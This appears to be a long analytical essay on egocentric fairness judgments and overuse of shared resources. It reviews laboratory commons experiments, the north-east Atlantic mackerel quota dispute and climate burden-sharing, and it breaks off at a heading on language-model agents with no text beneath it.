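| | Asked before and after | Asked only after |
|---|---|---|
| Index before discussion | 1.23 | not measured |
| Index after discussion | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Harvest if everyone took their fair share of 2,500 tonnes | 2,875 | 2,725 |
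| Actual harvest (tonnes) | 3,228 | 3,645 |

The groups with the lower index took 417 tonnes more, although they should have taken less if biased claims had driven the harvests. Students who had not answered beforehand took about 34 per cent more than they called fair, compared with about 12 per cent for those who had.

One possible reason is that writing down a fair share made people feel bound by it. This would have made them more attached to their claims, which kept the index higher, but also less willing to exceed them. If so, people who think about fairness early may be more stubborn in discussion but take fewer fish.

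The difference may also be due to chance. The overall average of 3,436 tonnes lies midway between the two harvests, so the researchers probably divided the groups about equally, with 15 or 16 in each condition. With so few groups, a difference of 417 tonnes would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the group harvests were below about 570 tonnes. I would not conclude much from the restraint that early questions seem to have produced, but the comparison also doesn't support the view that a lower index leads to a smaller catch.

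### What the conference changed

The starting index of 1.23 can only have come from the groups that answered before the conference, and their index afterward was 1.15. The overall fall from 1.23 to 1.11 therefore overstates the change within those groups, which was 0.08 rather than 0.12. Comparing people who were answering for the first time gives a larger effect, a fall from 1.23 before the conference to 1.09 after it. Thompson and Loewenstein had also compared first-time answers in their strike experiment, with a similar result.

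Kopelman and colleagues suggest in their review that communication may help people cooperate in social dilemmas partly because it weakens egocentric bias. The 1996 figures put a rough limit on how much weaker bias could have helped in this experiment. If everyone divides up 2,500 tonnes, a fall in bias of 8 percentage points amounts to 200 tonnes, and a fall of 14 points amounts to 350. Even after the conference, the groups exceeded the safe limit by 936 tonnes.

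The experiment could not test whether the conference reduced the harvests, because every group held one and there were no silent groups for comparison. In the 2016 study, the managers in the recreational roles planned to harvest 15 per cent less, on average, after a 30-minute discussion than before it. That study had no silent groups either, so some of the reduction may have come from having more time to think.

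Discussion can also work by changing what people expect of one another. *Cognitions and behavior in asymmetric social dilemmas* (2002), a comparison of Japanese and American groups, reports that being able to communicate affected the Americans' expectations more than those of the Japanese. In the 1996 experiment, students' expectations predicted their harvests better than their fairness judgments did, so a conference that made them trust one another might have reduced the catch without changing anyone's view of a fair share.

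The students may have found it harder to cooperate than real skippers would, because they met for only one exercise. According to the review, groups that interact repeatedly cooperate more than groups that form anew each time, and cooperation declines as the end of an interaction approaches. Skippers who will see each other at the harbour next season have more reason to keep a promise. The small size of the student groups may have made cooperation easier. The review cites Allison and others (1992), who found that members of small groups were more motivated to divide resources equally than members of large ones. A fishery with hundreds of boats may therefore find it harder to agree on a common rule than four students would.

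## Later experiments with people

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1996 fishery experiment, with the same unequal fleets and questions about fair shares, followed by private harvests. There also seems to be no recent experiment in which unequal users of a regrowing stock say what share is fair and then harvest for real money. Some later experiments measure fairness judgments but give participants no stock to deplete, and others measure harvests without asking participants what they think is fair.

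### Judging for other people

The clearest evidence that people's positions shape their view of fairness comes from a 2021 experiment that Neuber designed so that nobody could profit from their own decisions. He arranged pairs of subjects in a circle, and the members of each pair chose how to divide points within the next pair.

Each subject made two such choices. One was between an equal division and an efficient one, which gave the largest total number of points. The other was between an equal division and an equitable one, which rewarded people in proportion to what they had contributed. In each choice, the two principles favoured different members of the pair, and Neuber randomly assigned people to the roles that gained or lost.

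He also crossed the roles, which rules out simple favouritism. Suppose Anna's own role gains from efficiency in the first choice and from equity in the second. She decides for Ben, who gains from efficiency but loses from equity, and for Clara, for whom the reverse is true. If Anna just preferred Ben, she would side with him both times. If her own position has shaped her principles, she will choose efficiency first, which helps Ben, and then equity, which helps Clara. Subjects' choices tended to follow this second pattern.

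Neuber then asked subjects what they thought other people had chosen, and their guesses leaned in much the same direction as their own choices. He takes this as a sign that the bias is mostly unconscious. People who knew they were favoring their own side would have little reason to expect everyone else to favor it too, although people sometimes assume that others think as they do. Subjects who said they often try to see things from other people's point of view were less biased.

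This is better evidence of sincerity than the 1996 experiment could provide, but the bias did not disadvantage the subjects, and it may not survive when it does. Neuber's subjects also had no shared resource, so their views of what was fair could not add up to overuse.

Neuber's survey of earlier work mentions that in 2019 Hippel and Hoeppner successfully replicated the bargaining research that included the simulated strikes. It also describes a 1995 experiment by Babcock and others in which the bias was no longer statistically significant among subjects who learned which side they were on only after reading the instructions. People who already know their side seem to take in the same facts differently, and skippers always know which fleet is theirs before they hear the arguments.

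### Japanese and American students

Most of this research used Western subjects. In *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation*, Gelfand, Higgins and colleagues (2002) questioned whether the bias is a universal mental shortcut. They argued that Americans learn to feel good about themselves by standing out, whereas Japanese people learn to look for their own faults and fit in. If so, a bias that flatters the self should be weaker in Japan. They ran four studies with students in both countries.

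In the first study, students spent five minutes listing fair behaviours and five listing unfair ones. They began an item with "I" if they did it more than other people and with "They" if others did it more. The score was the number of flattering items minus the number of unflattering ones. In the second study, students described a recent conflict they had been in and rated how fair an objective third party would find each side's behaviour. In the third, they judged an offer in an imaginary negotiation over a newspaper-style advertisement for a gallery. In the fourth, pairs of students carried out that negotiation after rating how fair, trustworthy and honest they expected themselves and their counterpart to be.

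| Study | Students (US, Japan) | What the score measures | US | Japan | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69, 90 | Flattering minus unflattering items | 6.40 | 1.60 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 144, 205 | Own fairness minus the other side's | 2.18 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 36, 23 | Fairness of the other side's offer, out of 7 | 3.36 | 4.52 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 94, 86 | Own expected fairness minus the other side's | 2.43 | 0.80 | 0.7 |

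The last column is converted from the published test results. The conversion is rough for the third study, whose stated total of 56 students does not match the 59 in its two groups. That study is also the weakest because every student took the gallery's side, so the lower American ratings could reflect bias, tougher bargaining standards or a different way of using the seven-point scale.

In the other three studies, which compare the self with someone else, the Japanese average was also above zero, by 2.7 to 7 standard errors. So Gelfand and colleagues did find a bias in Japan, though a weaker one. Their cultural explanation and the older idea of a mental shortcut could both be partly right. Some of the gap may also reflect politeness, if Japanese students were more reluctant to praise themselves on a questionnaire.

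The fourth study offers some evidence that more than manners was involved. Forty of the 43 Japanese pairs (93 per cent) and 35 of the 47 American pairs (74 per cent) reached agreement. Among pairs that agreed, the Japanese earned 6,066 points on average and the Americans 5,449. Pairs with a stronger bias earned less, and the bias accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in earnings. But this correlation seems to have been calculated with the two countries pooled. If Japanese pairs simply shared more information about their priorities, they would have earned more whatever they thought of their own fairness, and the correlation would still appear.

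The studies also measured something different from the judgments of fair shares collected in 1996. A fisherman can think he is more honest than his rivals without thinking he deserves more fish, and the group egocentrism index depends only on how much fish people think they deserve.

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues returned to unequal positions in *Cognitions and behavior in asymmetric social dilemmas*, which compared Japanese and American groups. The Japanese groups cooperated more and were more likely to settle on equal allocation. This choice is informative because equal allocation works against parties with larger claims. In the earlier example of four fleets, equal shares would cut Fleet A's catch by two-thirds, so a large fleet that accepts the rule is putting a fairness judgment ahead of its own interest.

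But the Japanese groups also expected others to cooperate more. In 1996, expectations had predicted harvests better than fairness judgments did. The two countries differed in the rule people chose, their trust in one another and how much they cooperated, so the comparison can't show whether the rule or the trust produced the difference in cooperation.

### Unequal people who share a rule

In 1993, Van Dijk tested for the bias using a public-good dilemma, in which members of a group contribute to something that benefits all of them. He predicted that people would favour whichever contribution rule suited their own position, but their preferences did not show this pattern.

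*Coordination Rules in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Van Dijk and Wilke, 1995) reports later experiments that give an idea of what people may do instead. Each group of four faced either a public-good dilemma or a resource dilemma, and played it once. In the public-good dilemma, members earned a bonus if together they gave more than a threshold of 120 points. In the resource dilemma, they drew points from a common source and earned a bonus if they left more than 120 points in it. In the first two experiments, two members could give or take twice as much as the other two. In the third, all four could give or take the same amount, but two would each receive 33 per cent of the bonus and the other two 17 per cent each.

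In the public-good dilemma, people tended to give in proportion to what they had or stood to gain. Suppose the two richer members hold 80 points each and the two poorer ones 40. If everyone gives half, they give 40, 40, 20 and 20, for a total of 120, one point short of the bonus. In the resource dilemma, people made choices that reduced the differences in what everyone ended up with. For example, if the group can safely take 120 points, each member takes 30, including the two who could take more.

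The rule for the third experiment is harder to work out. With a bonus of 300 points, for example, two members get 99 each and the other two get 51 each. Everybody finishes with 105 if the first two take 6 points each from the source and the others take 54 each, which again makes 120. This requires the members with the larger bonus to give up nearly all of their harvest. Groups only tended in this direction, and few would have hit exact figures like these without talking, but the tendency is the opposite of what egocentric judgments would produce.

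The rule people followed in these experiments seems to have depended more on the type of problem than on their position within it. The threshold may be one reason. A member who claims too much can lose the group its bonus, including his own share, so he has to think about which rule the others will follow. In the 1996 fishery, an extra tonne was always profitable for the fleet that caught it. The safe limit also differed, since 120 points is a single known number, while damage to a fish stock grows gradually.

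People don't always converge, even when the problem is about giving. *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* describes five experiments in which people could support more than one public good. When the good with unequal returns was also the more efficient one, those who gained most from the inequality gave it more support. Those who gained least largely ignored efficiency and preferred the good with equal returns. People with no stake in the outcome expected much the same behaviour. This looks like the four fleets choosing among rules, where those who profited from efficiency favoured it and the rest favoured equality. But people's choices also affected their own earnings, and someone who cared only about money could have behaved the same way, so these results are weaker evidence of sincere judgment than Neuber's.

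Unequal positions therefore don't always produce the bias. It may be more likely when several rules are plausible and a person loses little by insisting on the wrong one, as is roughly the case in a large commercial fleet. Nobody seems to have varied both conditions in a single experiment, so this is a guess based on comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

### Smaller claims, larger takings

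If biased judgments cause overuse, making them less biased should lead people to take less. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) reports a series of experiments that come close to testing this prediction, and the prediction failed.

*When we expect selfish behavior*, a summary from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes experiments in which subjects decided on a fair division of a scarce resource. Half stated only how much it would be fair for them to take. The rest first considered what would be fair for the others, then wrote down a fair amount for every party. Those who had considered the others called a smaller amount fair for themselves. In one experiment, the resource was high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest, but those who had named the smaller fair amount then took more chips than the other subjects.

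When people imagine how a competitor sees the situation, they imagine a selfish competitor and take more so as not to lose out. Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) attribute it to cynical theories about how others will behave. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings, where people have less reason to expect others to take too much. This fits the explanation, because if thinking hard about a division generally made people take more, it should not matter whether the others are rivals.

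The result can be put in terms of the equation given earlier, in which the catch depends on the group egocentrism index and on how much people take relative to what they call fair. Take a group with an index of 1.20 whose members take exactly what they call fair. They harvest 120 per cent of the limit. Now suppose they consider one another's positions, so that the index falls to 1.08, but each of them takes 20 per cent more than he calls fair because he expects the others to do so:

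1.08 × 1.20 = 1.30

They now harvest 130 per cent of the limit, and their overuse has grown by half. A researcher who recorded only their judgments would miss this and report that the bias had fallen by more than half.

Epley and colleagues' results weaken the proposed link from biased judgments to harvests, since a change in judgments did not bring the expected change in taking. They also suggest that thinking about other people can lead someone to expect the worst of them and therefore take more, regardless of what anyone considers a fair share. This second effect was stronger in the chocolate-chip contest.

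Fairness judgments may still affect how much people harvest. Asking subjects to consider others changed both their judgments and their expectations, which pushed harvests in opposite directions. Subjects might have taken even more chips if their idea of a fair share had not shrunk. To measure the effect of the judgments alone, an experimenter would have to change them while keeping expectations the same.

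The way the experimenters changed the judgments may also have lowered people's claims partly through arithmetic rather than sympathy with the other side. A person who writes down only his own share can claim 40 per cent without noticing that this leaves three others with 20 per cent each, whereas writing down everyone's share forces him to make the total 100 per cent. If so, what people felt they deserved may have changed less than their answers did, and it is less surprising that they did not take less.

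A baking contest also differs from a fishery in ways that encourage people to take more. Taking chips gives a baker more to use and leaves rivals with less. The chips don't grow back, and nobody has to bake with the same supply next year. Skippers who depend on next season's fish might respond more cautiously to the thought of a selfish competitor, although Botelho's players made large early requests even under the threat of losing everything, which suggests otherwise.

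The pattern does have a parallel in 1996, when the groups with the lower index after the conference took more fish.

Judgments can also follow behaviour. Neuber describes a study by Konow (2000), in which people who had acted unfairly for their own gain later shifted their view of what was fair when they divided money between others. Konow thought they were easing the discomfort of having gone against their own beliefs. In the same way, a student who has privately settled on a large harvest may then come to regard it as fair. The data would show a correlation between fair shares and harvests, but the choice of harvest would have caused the fairness judgment. Asking about fairness first helps with this problem only if people have not already decided how much to harvest. Neuber also cites Cerrone and Engel (2019), who found that people who had revealed what they thought fair could still behave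 selfishly afterwards.

Correcting the bias can have unwanted effects even when there is no shared resource to take from. One of four studies in Caruso, Epley and Bazerman's *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* surveyed people who had written journal articles with two to five co-authors. Of the 484 people contacted, 197 replied. Some estimated only their own percentage of the work. The others listed their co-authors' initials, thought about what each had contributed and gave a percentage for everyone.

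Across the four studies, considering others' contributions left the people who had done the most less satisfied, and less keen to work with the group again, than those who had done little. Caruso and his co-authors suggest that the exercise made hard workers notice how little the rest had done. Fishing crews that have already halved their catch might have the same experience when they look closely at what neighbouring crews have done. This effect was stronger in cooperative groups, whereas reactive egoism was weaker in them, so the two probably have different causes. In both cases, people judged their own share more accurately but did not become easier to cooperate with.

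### Power without a better claim

All these experiments concern what people think they deserve. People can also differ in what they are able to take, and a few experiments examine that difference more directly.

Suppose four players share a fund of 40 tokens, and each may take up to 10. Each token a player takes pays that player $1. Each token left in the fund pays the group $3, divided equally, or 75 cents per player. If nobody takes any, everyone earns $30, and if everyone takes 10, they earn $10 each.

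One player now decides last, after seeing what the other three have left. If they took nothing, the last player earns $30 by also taking nothing, or $32.50 by taking 10 tokens, which leaves the others with $22.50 each. If the last player has no limit, he can take all 40 tokens and earn $40, which leaves the others with nothing and cuts the group's total from $120 to $40. Players who expect this will take their own 10 tokens first, and the fund is then certain to run out.

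*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) studied this kind of power in experiments. In the baseline games, everyone decided at the same time. In the main games, some players moved second and had enough power, as "bosses" or "kings", to greatly affect the group's total earnings and how equally people shared them. Each game had a public-good version and a common-pool version, so that the researchers could compare how people used power over what others had built up and over what was already there. Every game lasted a single period, so the others could not respond to a powerful player's choice in a later round.

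In games like these, an observer cannot judge a powerful player's sense of fairness from his taking a great deal, because the money is enough to explain it. Restraint is more informative about what he considers fair. In Van Dijk and Wilke's resource dilemmas, for example, members who could take twice as much as others still tended towards equal outcomes, although the bonus also gave them a selfish reason to be careful.

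Unequal power is common in irrigation, because farmers near the head of a canal can take water before it reaches anyone else. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* describes laboratory experiments modelled on small irrigation systems, in which people first decide how much to invest in the shared canal and then how much water to take. The investment stage gives the people downstream some power, because they can stop investing in the canal if too little water reaches them, and then the people upstream lose water too.

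In field experiments on commons dilemmas where participants had unequal positions, groups that did well also tended to have more equitable outcomes. Janssen and Rollins (2012) tried to explain this pattern with a computer model in *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*. In their model, this kind of cooperation could evolve if the agents also regularly took part in easier dilemmas where their positions were equal. Fair division may help groups succeed by keeping everyone investing, but it may also be that groups whose members already trust each other find it easier both to invest and to share.

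Of the experiments on power, Kopelman's stay closest to the 1996 fishery. In *The effect of culture and power on cooperation in commons dilemmas*, Kopelman (2009) gave managers from Germany, Hong Kong, Israel and the United States positions of high or low economic power in a simulated commons. Compared with the Germans and Americans, the Israeli managers were more inclined to take more with high power than with low power. The managers from Hong Kong voluntarily took less when they had high power.

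If a strong position led everyone to the same self-serving idea of fairness, and people acted on it, both groups would have taken more. Kopelman has suggested that some people see power as permission to pursue their own goals, while others see it as a responsibility. On that view, a person's position matters less than how he interprets it. But as the 2016 paper explains, high power in this line of research comes with a larger past catch. These managers therefore also had a better claim, so the experiment does not isolate power the way a last move does.

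The 2016 study by Kopelman and colleagues also looked at whether managers in the weaker, recreational position responded to who held the stronger one. It used data from the same 1999 to 2002 collection as the 2009 paper, so the two studies are not independent. It did not report judgments of fair shares, so it can't count as a replication of the 1996 finding on bias.

Only the managers from Hong Kong changed their harvests according to the stronger party's nationality. After the discussion, they cut their planned catch by an average of 40 per cent if the stronger party was German and 26 per cent if American, but raised it by 16 per cent if the stronger party was Israeli.

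The exact percentages are unreliable because only 50 managers were from Hong Kong, spread over those three kinds of counterpart, and the overall interaction between the two cultures was only just significant (p = 0.04). The study also suggests that expecting selfishness does not always make people take more. After meeting an Israeli counterpart, managers expected that person to take 18 per cent more, on average, than they had first thought. But among the American managers, the change in their own harvests did not depend reliably on whom they had met.

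## Evidence from real fisheries and climate burden-sharing

Six governments share north-east Atlantic mackerel, and the total catch has exceeded scientific advice every year since at least 2010. The case has no experimental controls, but the claims are public. Governments announce their quotas, and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the intergovernmental body that advises them on fish stocks, publishes catches by country.

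The six are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. Negotiators call them the coastal states because the mackerel live in their waters. Russia fishes the stock too, mainly in international waters, but does not count as a coastal state.

### Three grounds for a share

The EU relies mainly on historical catch. The Pelagic Advisory Council, which advises the European Commission, puts the EU's current share at 21.85 per cent in its letter *Northeast Atlantic Mackerel* (2026) and asks the Commission to defend "historic sharing arrangements".

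A party's share of the historical catch depends on which years are counted. According to the catch tables in ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), Iceland took less than 1 per cent of the total from 1998 to 2007 and 14 per cent from 2014 to 2023. The countries now in the EU caught about 37 per cent in 2006 and 18 per cent in 2024. The EU can argue that its share fell because other parties raised their own quotas, and that counting recent years would reward them for doing so. Inarra and Skonhoft object to quotas based on past catch for much the same reason.

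The second ground is the share of the fish found in each party's waters, which fisheries negotiators call zonal attachment. In *Impact of Brexit on EU fishing quotas*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Scholaert explains that Iceland and Greenland entered the fishery after 2006 as the stock moved north-west. In the ICES figures, the Norwegian Sea and the waters around the Faroes, Iceland and Greenland produced less than a tenth of the catch in 2006 and 61 per cent in 2021. Catches are an imperfect guide to where the mackerel are, because boats also go where they have permission to fish. The fish may move again. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014, then fell to 14,789 in 2024.

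The third is economic dependence. Ireland's quota for the main western part of the stock fell from 78,052 tonnes in 2020 to 18,705 in 2026, according to Scholaert. An Irish skipper told RTÉ that his boat had fished for 14 days in 2026 and that nine families depended on it. Another speaker in the same report called the fish "rightfully a resource of the Irish nation".

All three grounds are reasonable. Iceland gets a small share if the split is based on catches before 2006 and a much larger one if it is based on where the fish are now. The reverse is roughly true for the EU.

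### Adding up the claims

In December 2025 the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a catch limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and on their own shares of it. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) lists shares that add up to 79.45 per cent. That leaves 20.55 per cent for everyone else, less than the EU alone claims.

Russia then set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, which the European Commission described as 22.5 per cent of the total allowable catch, The Brussels Times reported. SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* questions which total this refers to, since the parties never all agreed on one. It is probably 299,010 tonnes, because Russia's quota is 22.6 per cent of that figure, a match allowing for rounding, but 38.7 per cent of the 174,357 tonnes that ICES had advised. The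 Russian and four-party percentages therefore use the same total, and they add up to 102 per cent before the EU and Greenland take anything.

| Party | Share of 299,010 tonnes | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24% | 84,440 |
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 75,829 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 39,918 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 37,376 |
| Russia | 22.6% | 67,548 |
| European Union | 21.85% | 65,334 |
| Greenland (inferred) | about 6.2% | about 18,500 |
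| Total | about 130% | about 389,000 |

Greenland's figure is an inference from the Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025), which estimates that the deal would hold the coastal states' combined fishing to around 107.5 per cent of the limit, compared with almost 118 per cent without it. If the 107.5 per cent includes the EU's 21.85 per cent, about 6.2 per cent remains for Greenland. The four governments evidently knew when they signed that the coastal states' claims together exceeded the limit, even without Russia's.

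The total of 130 per cent resembles a group egocentrism index of 1.30, but it is the sum of quotas that governments announced, which may differ from the quotas they privately consider fair.

### A higher limit as well as larger shares

Incompatible shares explain only part of the excess over scientific advice. ICES advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026. The claims total 389,000 tonnes, which is 2.2 times that amount and about 215,000 tonnes above it. Nearly 125,000 tonnes of the excess come from the four parties' choice of a limit 71 per cent above the advice, and the other 90,000 come from shares that add up to more than 100 per cent.

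The four parties' limit of 299,010 tonnes is one of the catch options that ICES assessed. ICES estimated that there were 2.74 million tonnes of spawning mackerel in 2025, below a danger threshold of 3.07 million, the smallest spawning stock that had produced plenty of young fish in the past. It calculated the 299,010-tonne option by reducing the normal fishing rate in proportion to the shortage of spawning fish. With that catch, the stock would have a 57 per cent chance of being below the threshold in 2027. The chance would be 50 per cent with a catch of 174,357 tonnes and 39 per cent with no fishing.

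There was some room for disagreement about the safe limit. Young fish whose numbers ICES had to assume made up more than 40 per cent of the spawning stock forecast for 2027, and ICES warned that its advice was sensitive to those assumptions. The Pelagic Advisory Council (2026) complained, apparently about this forecast, that a drafting group had overruled the expert working group about which past years to use.

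The two disputes may also worsen each other. Norway landed about 250,000 tonnes in 2024. Under the scientific advice, its agreed share would have been 49,000 tonnes, a cut of four-fifths, but the higher limit raised it to 84,000. Governments that cannot take fish from one another can still reduce everyone's cuts by setting a higher total limit.

Catches already exceeded the advice before Iceland became a large fishing party. In 2003, when Iceland caught almost nothing, the total catch was 25 per cent above the advice. ICES reports that since 2010 the parties' combined unilateral quotas have led to catches averaging 39 per cent above the advice.

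| Year | Scientific advice (tonnes) | Declared quotas as % of advice | Catch as % of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 922,064 | 118 | 112 |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 141 | 127 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 149 | 132 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 152 | 135 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 134 | 121 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 132 | 131 (estimate) |

The catch was smaller than the declared quotas in each of these years. Part of the gap may exist because the quotas include uncaught fish carried over from the year before. Still, a sum of claims overstates the damage if some parties catch less than the share they claim.

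The jump between 2020 and 2021 came when a sharing agreement broke down. From 2014 to 2020 the EU (which then included the UK), Norway and the Faroe Islands divided most of the limit among themselves and reserved 15.6 per cent for newcomers. Scholaert puts the combined quotas of all parties in 2020 at 21.5 per cent above the limit, which implies that countries outside the agreement claimed about 37 per cent of it, more than twice the reserve. After Brexit this partial agreement ended, and Norway and the Faroes raised their shares. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway establishes a national quota for Northeast Atlantic Mackerel for 2021* (2021) announced a quota of 298,299 tonnes, or 35 per cent of that year's scientific advice.

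### From failed talks to a larger quota

The EU at first kept to the scientific advice for 2026. It set a provisional limit of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of the year, 90 per cent of what ICES had recommended for the full year. Talks among the coastal states on 5 and 6 March then failed. In *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026), the European Commission blamed the other parties for not showing the flexibility they had promised, and called the EU the only party that had "consistently set its legitimate share in a stable manner".

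On 30 March the EU adopted the higher limit after all. The share it called legitimate stayed at 21.85 per cent, but that now came to about 65,000 tonnes instead of 38,000. In a letter quoted by FiskerForum, a senior Commission official wrote that the change would "ensure a level playing field" for EU fishers. The EU had taken a larger catch than it thought wise because others were doing so. That fits distrust better than a biased idea of a fair share, although a level playing field is itself an argument about fairness.

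In June the members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters there, adopted measures against Russian catches despite Russia's objection. Since 28 August the measures have capped Russia's mackerel catch in those waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling Russian vessels above the cap or helping them transfer their fish.

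The cap is half a per cent of the 299,010 tonnes, whereas Russia had claimed more than 22 per cent and had caught about 9 per cent of the total in 2024. The Commission accused Russia of raising its quota, which was very high as a share of the limit but, at 67,548 tonnes, was less than the 84,526 tonnes Russia landed in 2024. A party that judges its fair amount in tonnes will seem to others to claim more and more as the limit falls, even while it cuts its catch.

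At the end of September, ICES raised its advised mackerel catch for 2027 by 102 per cent, to just under 353,000 tonnes. In *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, Jonassen (2026) attributes the rise to a spawning stock that is back above the precautionary limit. The stock recovered in a year when the parties' quotas were more than twice the advice, which a simple account of rival claims driving a stock to collapse does not predict.

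The outcome was better than ICES had thought most likely, but not very improbable. Its 2025 forecast gave the spawning stock a 35 to 43 per cent chance of being above the danger threshold in 2027 if catches were between 299,010 and 435,390 tonnes. The advised catch can double without the number of fish doubling, because ICES cuts its advice more sharply when a stock is below the threshold. This is partly why the advice for 2026 was so low. If ICES has returned to its usual formula, which would have allowed 299,010 tonnes a year earlier, most of the increase comes from the change of formula and only about 54,000 tonnes from a more favourable assessment of the stock. The new figure is also less than half of the advice for 2024.

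Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, from the Russian trade press, reports that the six coastal states met in London from 20 to 22 October 2026 and accepted the advice as their limit for 2027. They did not agree on shares. NEAFC later adopted the same total, with 1,765 tonnes for Russia and penalties for exceeding it. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that Russia voted against. Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* reports that the Faroe Islands made their own deal with Russia, allowing Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel in 2027.

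If the agreement on the total holds, it removes what was the larger source of excess in 2026, but the precedent is poor. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that the same six parties agreed in October 2024 on 576,958 tonnes as the right level for 2025. The quotas declared for that year came to 760,714 tonnes.

### Sincere claims and bargaining positions

The mackerel figures show that the governments' claims are incompatible and that catches exceed the advised limit, but they don't show that anyone's view of what is fair is biased. The figures would be the same if every negotiator privately thought his own government's claim excessive.

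Some of the claims look like bargaining positions. Norway set itself 35 per cent in 2021, accepted 31 per cent in a 2024 agreement with the UK and the Faroes, and then 28.24 per cent when Iceland joined in December. Norwegian officials may have come to see the others' point of view, but the figures would look the same if Norway had opened high and settled for less. The UK's share is even harder to interpret as an opinion about fairness. The December agreement gives it 25.36 per cent before transfers from the other three parties and 30.55 per cent after them, probably in return for access to British waters. According to a footnote, this does not affect the 27.83 per cent in the UK's post-Brexit treaty with the EU.

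In its letter, the Pelagic Advisory Council makes an openly strategic argument when it warns that if the EU lowered its share as a negotiating move, the other parties would benefit at the EU's expense. That reason for not giving way would apply whether or not 21.85 per cent was fair. The Council also describes the EU as the compliant party that is "paying the price for overfishing by other Coastal States", which may well be a sincere grievance.

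Governments also answer to voters and industries. When Ireland, supported by twelve other member states, raised the mackerel dispute, the EU's fisheries commissioner called the EU's interests in the stock "non-negotiable", according to Agence Europe's *Thirteen EU Member States hope for fair international agreement on mackerel fisheries*. A commissioner who privately thought 18 per cent was reasonable would have found it hard to tell those states. Domestic pressure can therefore keep a claim high even if the person making it is unbiased, and it may also explain why a party holds out when a compromise would leave it with more fish later.

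### Asking people what is fair

In *Fair Air*, a paper on fairness in environmental economics, Johansson-Stenman and Konow (2010) distinguish stakeholders, whose own payoffs depend on a division, from impartial spectators, who judge a division between other people. Drawing on experiments with these two roles, they argue that much of the apparent disagreement about fairness comes from stakeholders' biases and that spectators agree with one another more.

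If they are right, a mackerel dispute has an answer that most outsiders would accept, and the parties fail to see it because of their own positions in the dispute. But spectators may also agree because laboratory divisions are simple, usually involving two people, a sum of money and one or two facts about who earned it. The mackerel parties have three kinds of claim and no agreed base period, and outsiders might disagree about those too.

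In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2011), Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues asked university students in the United States and China how the two countries should divide the cost of reducing greenhouse gas emissions. When the countries were named, each group favoured a division that put less of the cost on its own country. The disagreement shrank when the researchers disguised the countries' identities.

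Disguising the countries works much like swapping the parties' positions. If the American students had cared more about one principle, such as current ability to pay, they would have applied it to the disguised countries too. They were not negotiating a treaty, so strategy is an unlikely explanation, though some may have felt that loyal citizens should back their own side. The country names could also have affected their judgments for reasons other than self-interest, such as distrust of the other government. The students were not deciding how much to emit, so the study is evidence of biased judgment but doesn't show whether such judgments affect what countries do. Nobody seems to have run the same test on Norwegian and Irish skippers by showing them the mackerel catches with the country names removed.

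Climate negotiators can choose among principles, much as the four fleets could choose among rules. Suppose one country has 100 million people who emit 10 tonnes each, and another has 400 million who emit 2.5 tonnes each. Each country emits 1,000 million tonnes, and together they must halve their emissions to 1,000 million. Equal percentage cuts allow each country 500 million tonnes. Equal emissions per person allow the first 200 million and the second 800 million. If each country follows the principle that allows it more, they emit 1,300 million tonnes, 30 per cent more than they agreed.

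In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010) surveyed people involved in international climate policy about which equity principles different countries and regions supported. These principles included equal emissions per person, ability to pay and the rule that polluters should pay. For the most part, respondents thought that a region supported the principles that were cheaper for it, as Parson and Zeckhauser had expected of negotiators.

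The survey also asked why regions used these arguments. Respondents were more likely to give a creditable reason, such as concern for fairness, when judging their own region. Negotiators may therefore see another delegation's appeal to equity as self-interested and a similar appeal by their own side as principled. This bias in explaining motives could make agreement harder even if every delegation were sincere. But the evidence consists of reports about what regions support, and respondents who expect self-interest may see it where it is absent. The close match with costs also cannot by itself show whether delegations chose a principle because it would cost them less or came to believe in it for that reason.

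In *Warming Assessment of the Bottom-up Paris Agreement Emissions Pledges*, Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen (2018) calculated what happens when every country uses the most lenient principle available to it. They used five principles to divide among countries a global emissions path that would keep warming well below 2°C, then gave each country the largest of its five allowances. The total of these allowances for 2030 matched the emissions that countries had pledged under the Paris Agreement. If countries continued to choose this way, the median estimate of warming by 2100 was 2.3°C.

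This applies the calculation for the four fleets to the whole world, and the result is strikingly close to the real pledges. However, only the totals match. Some countries pledged more than their most lenient allowance and others less, and these differences can cancel out. A government might also have pledged what it thought its industries and voters would tolerate, then looked for a principle to defend the pledge.

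## Language-model agents sharing a resource on equal terms

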